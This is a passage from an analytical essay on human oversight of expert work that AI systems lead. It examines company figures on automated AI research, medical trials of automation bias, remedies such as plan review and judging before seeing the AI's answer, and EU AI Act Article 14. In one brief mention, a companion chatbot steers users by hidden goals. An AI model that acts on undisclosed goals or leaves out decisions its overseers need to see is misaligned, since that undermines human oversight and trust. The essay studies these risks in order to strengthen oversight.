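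Counting better choices also doesn't show how much each one matters. If the steps where people did better include the ones that prevent a month of wasted work, it may still be wise to let people choose. According to the same summary, people at Anthropic still have the advantage in deciding which problems matter and in recognising dead ends. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a path where efficiency keeps growing but people keep control of the direction.

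### Interventions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, while agents take on more of the steps in between.

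OpenAI's agents still need human help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Researchers gave the agents the tasks, and a classifier judged whether they had succeeded.

OpenAI takes this as evidence that agents need significant steering, which seems fair, but agents may also have finished almost half of those tasks with no steering at all. The figure covers only tasks that ended well and doesn't distinguish one intervention from ten. Stopping an agent from pursuing a wrong hypothesis also directs the work much more than telling it where a file is.

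A fall in the intervention rate would also be hard to interpret, because people intervene less when agents make fewer mistakes but also when they have less time to check the agents' work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour, and more researchers were running several agents at once. A researcher who used to watch one agent and now runs four may give each a quarter of the attention, so the intervention rate could drop even if the agents haven't improved.

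OpenAI also classified its coding agents' text output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, because a plan takes very few words. An agent could decide in one sentence which experiment to run, then write 2,000 lines of code to run it, and planning would be a tiny share of the text. For the same reason, word counts were a poor guide to who leads in chat.

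### Outside checks

Both companies have reasons to describe their models as highly capable and their people as firmly in charge, so it is hard to guess in which direction their figures might be wrong. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, points out that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A company's figures are more useful for following a trend, as long as the method stays the same, than for comparing companies. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's "more than half" can't be compared because the first is a share of all research work and the second is a share of successful tasks of a certain length.

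Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to take the conclusions largely on trust, even though an outsider drew them.

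An independent experiment could test the work itself by giving agents two questions that a team of researchers has already answered but not published. If the agents did all the engineering but the researchers rejected both results, an automation scale could still rate the project very highly, since the agents carried out nearly every step. The failure would show up only when someone who knew the question judged the answer.

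Two such cases couldn't show how often agents fail, and the researchers might prefer results that resembled their own. In a fair test, they would also judge first attempts by other people, without knowing which attempts came from agents. But they would be unusually well placed to judge because they would already know the questions well, unlike someone who asks an agent to investigate a new question.

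## What a change of lead means for human oversight of expert work

To oversee a model's work, an expert has to know which decisions it involved, be able to judge them independently of the model, be able to change course, and have the authority and time to stop the work. When the model proposes the steps, any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

### Four conditions of oversight

The hydrologist knew she had accepted a script, but not that the model had also decided why the water level was falling, because it never presented the cause as a choice. Writing down the work's constraints in advance is one way to expose such decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that human colleagues pick up the reasons behind a task through conversation and shared background, while a person who delegates to an AI agent has to state them in a form the agent can follow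 and the person can later inspect. If the hydrologist had written that she wanted to rule out pumping before blaming an instrument, the missing check would have been easy to spot.

To judge independently, she needs some basis that didn't come from the model. After three messages about drift, the obvious question is whether the script corrects it properly. She could check that carefully and never ask whether the sensor had drifted at all.

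Changing the direction of a conversation takes effort from the person, and the model has to follow the change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Accepting a chatbot's offer is likewise easier than objecting to it. Even if the person does object, models often do worse when the task changes midway through a conversation.

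The last condition, authority and time, depends on when the request for approval comes. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that asking for approval after an irreversible action is only notification. The hydrologist could safely reject the draft paragraph, but if an agent had already sent six wrongly corrected series to a public database, she couldn't undo the submission. Authority is also little use without time to read the work. The AI companies' figures on who leads their research don't show how long anyone spent checking it.

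### Decisions that reach the expert

How much does it matter which decisions the model puts to the person? Take an invented task with 10 decisions, each equally likely to contain an error. The expert catches 80% of the errors in decisions that the model puts to her, and 10% of those in decisions that it makes silently. If the model puts *k* of the 10 decisions to her, the share of errors she catches is:

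share caught = [0.8*k* + 0.1(10 − *k*)] / 10

With four decisions put to her, she catches 38% of the errors. With eight, she catches 66%. Each extra decision adds seven percentage points.

The share of errors a user catches doesn't depend on who speaks more, or on who has control under the rules from the telephone studies. Users catch 66% of the errors when the model asks eight questions, even though it may choose every next step and write most of the words. With a model that quietly obeys every command, users may be in control throughout but catch only 38%.

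This assumes that she stays equally alert however many decisions she sees. If eight questions tire her and she catches only 45% of the errors put to her, she is back at 38% overall after twice the work. The decisions also rarely matter equally. With nine of the ten put to her, she would catch 73% of the errors. But if the tenth is whether the problem lies with the sensor or the water, she would still miss an error there nine times in ten, and that error could make the other nine decisions irrelevant. A count of decisions put to the expert therefore needs to weight each one by how much depends on it.

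### Wrong advice in medical trials

Letting a model lead may weaken expert oversight in three ways. Because the model proposes the steps, it determines what the expert checks. Its proposal also becomes the starting point for her own judgement, an effect psychologists call anchoring. And if she makes fewer judgements herself, she may get worse at making them.

Most of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine, where researchers can plant a wrong answer and see who accepts it. The clearest figures are from a somewhat older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell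 from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience made the drop smaller, but it was still large. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the product was simulated.

A trial with a chatbot found a smaller effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan on diagnosing six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group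 with sound advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points.

But the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist only because physicians given wrong advice missed the help the others received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below it.

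Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the good and bad effects of AI advice separately. In their study, 46 physicians, nearly all dermatologists past their residency, each answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They rated whether the citations supported that answer and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

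According to the published counts, CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%. The 80% in the invented example looks generous by comparison, although some of these questions were hard, and in 44 of the 92 the physician had been wrong before seeing CORA's answer.

All these trials put the wrong answer in front of the expert, so they bear on the 80% in the invented example and provide almost no evidence about the 10%. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that human-factors research distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. The hydrologist nearly made both, by following the advice about the sensor and overlooking the farm. To test for omissions, researchers would have to leave something important out of the advice and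 see who noticed. This is harder than planting a wrong diagnosis, but it would address the worry about the agenda much more directly.

None of these trials could detect a decline in skill either, because each tested how people performed with an AI system, not how they performed unaided before and after long-term use. *Trusting the Tool* cites work in which fluent assistance made people feel they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. This is a reason to worry about people who are still becoming experts, but it doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have.

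### When following the model is good judgement

The same figures also support the opposing case. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, physicians corrected almost five wrong answers for each right one they gave up. But CORA answered 87.5% of these questions correctly, so accepting all its answers would have produced 92 errors instead of the 128 the physicians made. Someone who cares more about patients than about who is in charge could reasonably ask what purpose the physicians' independent judgement served.

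A model can also raise something the expert would have missed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which clinicians diagnosed written cases, then consulted a customised GPT-4 and could revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and fell in 12. Some of the gain may come from having a second look, since no group reconsidered its answers without AI. But the weakest answers improved most, and very low scores became much rarer.

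Professionals may also be less gullible than the experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that did and didn't find automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies where experts did a realistic version of their own job, the evidence was much weaker or absent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computational pathology, automation bias "in its purest form" occurred only about 7% of the time. Time pressure seemed to make people follow wrong advice more closely but didn't make the bias more frequent, though the study had few cases.

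A clarifying question can give the hydrologist back the choice of framing. If she follows a suggestion because she can see that it is sound, she has lost no control. People who employ good advisers follow most of their advice, and it would be odd to tell them to refuse more of it to stay in charge.

I think this argument succeeds against anyone who treats every followed suggestion as a loss of control.

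When an AI system's advice is right, an expert who follows it because she endorses it looks the same as one who merely defers, so her agreement doesn't show that she has good reasons for following. But an expert who endorses the advice she follows should accept sound suggestions far more often than unsound ones, while one who merely defers should accept both at about the same rate.

Chanda and colleagues' counts allow a rough version of this test:

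| Physician's view of CORA's citations | Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supported its answer | 76.9% | 65.2% | 12 points |
| None supported its answer | 34.0% | 8.0% | 26 points |
| All decisions | 64.3% | 35.4% | 29 points |

Overall, the physicians distinguished good advice from bad, but once they believed that a citation supported CORA's answer, they followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. The numbers are small (the 65.2% is 15 of 23 cases). The citations also may not have caused the change, because physicians already persuaded by CORA may have read them more favorably. The two columns also cover different situations, since people have more reason to hold on to an answer when it is right. A better test would give comparable experts either a sound or an unsound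 suggestion at the same point in the same task and measure how much their response changes.

### Plans, first judgements and hidden instructions

One proposed remedy is to supervise the plan as well as the final output. Some people already work this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers configure controls before they write a prompt, and plan with the agent before it starts. In the invented example, a visible plan would let the expert see more decisions while they are still easy to change.

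*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of supervision with 13 volunteers at an industry research lab. A model split each question into steps for several agents and drew the plan as a graph. The plans could contain errors, which participants had to find and fix before giving a final answer. Each person worked on four questions with each of two versions of the tool. The basic version let them edit steps by hand or ask for a revision of the whole plan. The advanced version also let them request changes to a selected part, and merge or split steps with the model's help.

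The extra tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the results. Participants answered correctly in 71% of tasks with the basic version and 63% with the advanced one, a difference of four tasks out of 52. Both versions showed people the plan, and no group saw only the outputs, so the study can't show whether seeing the plan helped. The conference's summary of He and colleagues' paper therefore goes too far in presenting it as evidence that people can effectively supervise plans instead of only checking final outputs.

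The study suggests where the remedy might fall short. Plans in the two versions averaged 2.9 and 2.8 out of 3 for containing the essential steps, yet more than a quarter of the final answers in each version were wrong. Many errors must therefore have arisen in details or execution that this score didn't cover, so someone who approves a sound plan still has to check the results. Participants also checked less as they tired, moving from careful inspection of intermediate results to accepting whatever looked plausible, even though on average they said they usually verified a model's output. This happened in sessions of 70 to 171 minutes, which is shorter than most working days.

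Correcting only part of a plan can also produce worse results. In a separate test without people, He and colleagues had a model repair broken plans for maths problems. When a step was missing, the repaired plan gave the right answer 86% of the time if the model rewrote the whole plan, but 13% if it saw and rewrote only the selected part. An expert who limits a correction to the part she understands may therefore get a worse result than if she let the model start again, although a full rewrite would give her a whole new plan to review.

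A second remedy is to require the expert to record her own judgement before she sees the model's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the techniques that reduce over-reliance. It didn't prevent over-reliance in Chanda and colleagues' experiment. Every physician answered first, but physicians still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA wrongly disagreed with it. The experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so physicians might have given up more right answers without the rule.

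Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. The clinicians' unaided answers scored 75% on average, compared with 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, though clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. These results are weak evidence against having clinicians make an independent judgement first. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that drew clinicians towards its answers was likely to raise their scores, and the researchers planted no errors to test what happens when the AI is wrong.

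When clinicians in the trial went first, they pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, but 3% when the AI did. Telling the model to disregard the clinician's answers didn't reliably prevent this. To apply the remedy, the hydrologist should therefore write down what she thinks is wrong with the well but keep it from the model until it has given its own view, since she may otherwise mistake a repetition of her own answer for a second opinion.

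Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a cue that shows experts where to look. In it, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the best direct evidence for any remedy discussed here, but the planted errors may make the cue look more effective than it would be in practice. Other models can probably spot an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one they would all make. If they all misread a falling curve as sensor drift, for example, the light would be green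 despite the error.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the farm's pumping log would make checking that easy, but another page on how sensors drift would not. This is another reason to be wary of the Claude records, where explanation requests became more common in high-stakes work as critique declined.

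Letting people see a system's instructions on request would address only the part of the lead that someone wrote down. The closest evidence comes from a study of the companion chatbot Day, but users read the hidden goals only at the end, so nobody knows whether they would have steered differently had they known earlier. The hydrologist could learn from the instructions why a chatbot keeps offering to do more. She couldn't learn why the model attributed the problem to the sensor, if that came from training or from a guess about her data. Publishing instructions takes a company little effort and may well be worth doing anyway.

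Most of these remedies require extra time or effort from the expert, as question mode did in the experiments on inventing products. If an organisation adopts them while also expecting people to supervise more work, those people are likely to complete the oversight paperwork without doing much of the checking.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require some of this for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build them into the system or identify them for implementation by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

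The people who oversee the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its capacities and limits and monitor its operation, including for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
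- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar

The last two cover changing course and stopping quite well. The first and third partly cover knowing which decisions the system made, but a person could monitor a system for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly without learning that it had chosen between two explanations. For example, a fluent explanation that attributes a problem to a sensor shows no obvious malfunction. Article 14 also doesn't mention the time a person needs for review.

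The law protects independent judgement least, requiring only that overseers remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on AI and its faults, but wrong advice still lowered their scores. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, question whether anyone can enforce this requirement. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer often controls the context. For example, a hospital decides how many cases each doctor reviews in an hour, even if the provider has warned it about over-reliance.

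The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 14 is in the second. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products that EU safety law already covers from 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

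Much expert work with chatbots may not fall under the article. As Lewis Silkin notes, not every AI system used in a listed sector is high-risk. A general chatbot that helps a hydrologist draft a report on a monitoring well probably doesn't count as high-risk, even if a water company later relies on the report.

### Steering measures as warning signs

If an organisation monitored only uptake, the share of a model's suggestions that an expert follows, to detect when the lead in a conversation moves towards the model, it would get many false alarms. Uptake is the obvious measure because it is easy to count, but it can also rise when the model improves. Suppose an expert follows 90% of sound suggestions and 30% of unsound ones. With a model whose suggestions are sound 70% of the time, her uptake is 72%. If a better model raises that to 95%, her uptake rises to 87%, although her judgement hasn't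 changed. A colleague who follows 87% of suggestions, whether or not they are sound, would have the same uptake.

Semantic transfer entropy has a similar weakness, because it could rise if the expert simply asked the model for more facts.

A useful baseline would compare the expert with herself on similar tasks, at a similar stage of similarly long conversations. The stage matters because human experts also led more towards the end of the telephone calls. The baseline would have to restart whenever the company changed the model or its instructions, unless someone had checked how good the new suggestions were.

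Most importantly, the organisation would need to plant some suggestions it knows to be wrong, and remove them before the work is used. These would show whether experts catch fewer errors as they accept more suggestions. They would have to include wrong framings and omissions as well as wrong facts, or the test would miss the mistakes that experts are least likely to notice. Results would also take time to accumulate. An expert who catches six of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate between about 30% and 85%, so a manager's ranking of individuals on such a test would mostly reflect luck. Pooling results across a department could show fairly quickly whether people had stopped catching errors after a new model arrived.

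*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that evaluations of oversight measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and how well people recover from failures, not just whether an approval button exists. An organisation could use a steering measure to decide when to run that more demanding evaluation. For example, if a team's uptake rises from 60% to 85% while its members halve the time they spend on each reply, it would be worth planting errors to find out why.
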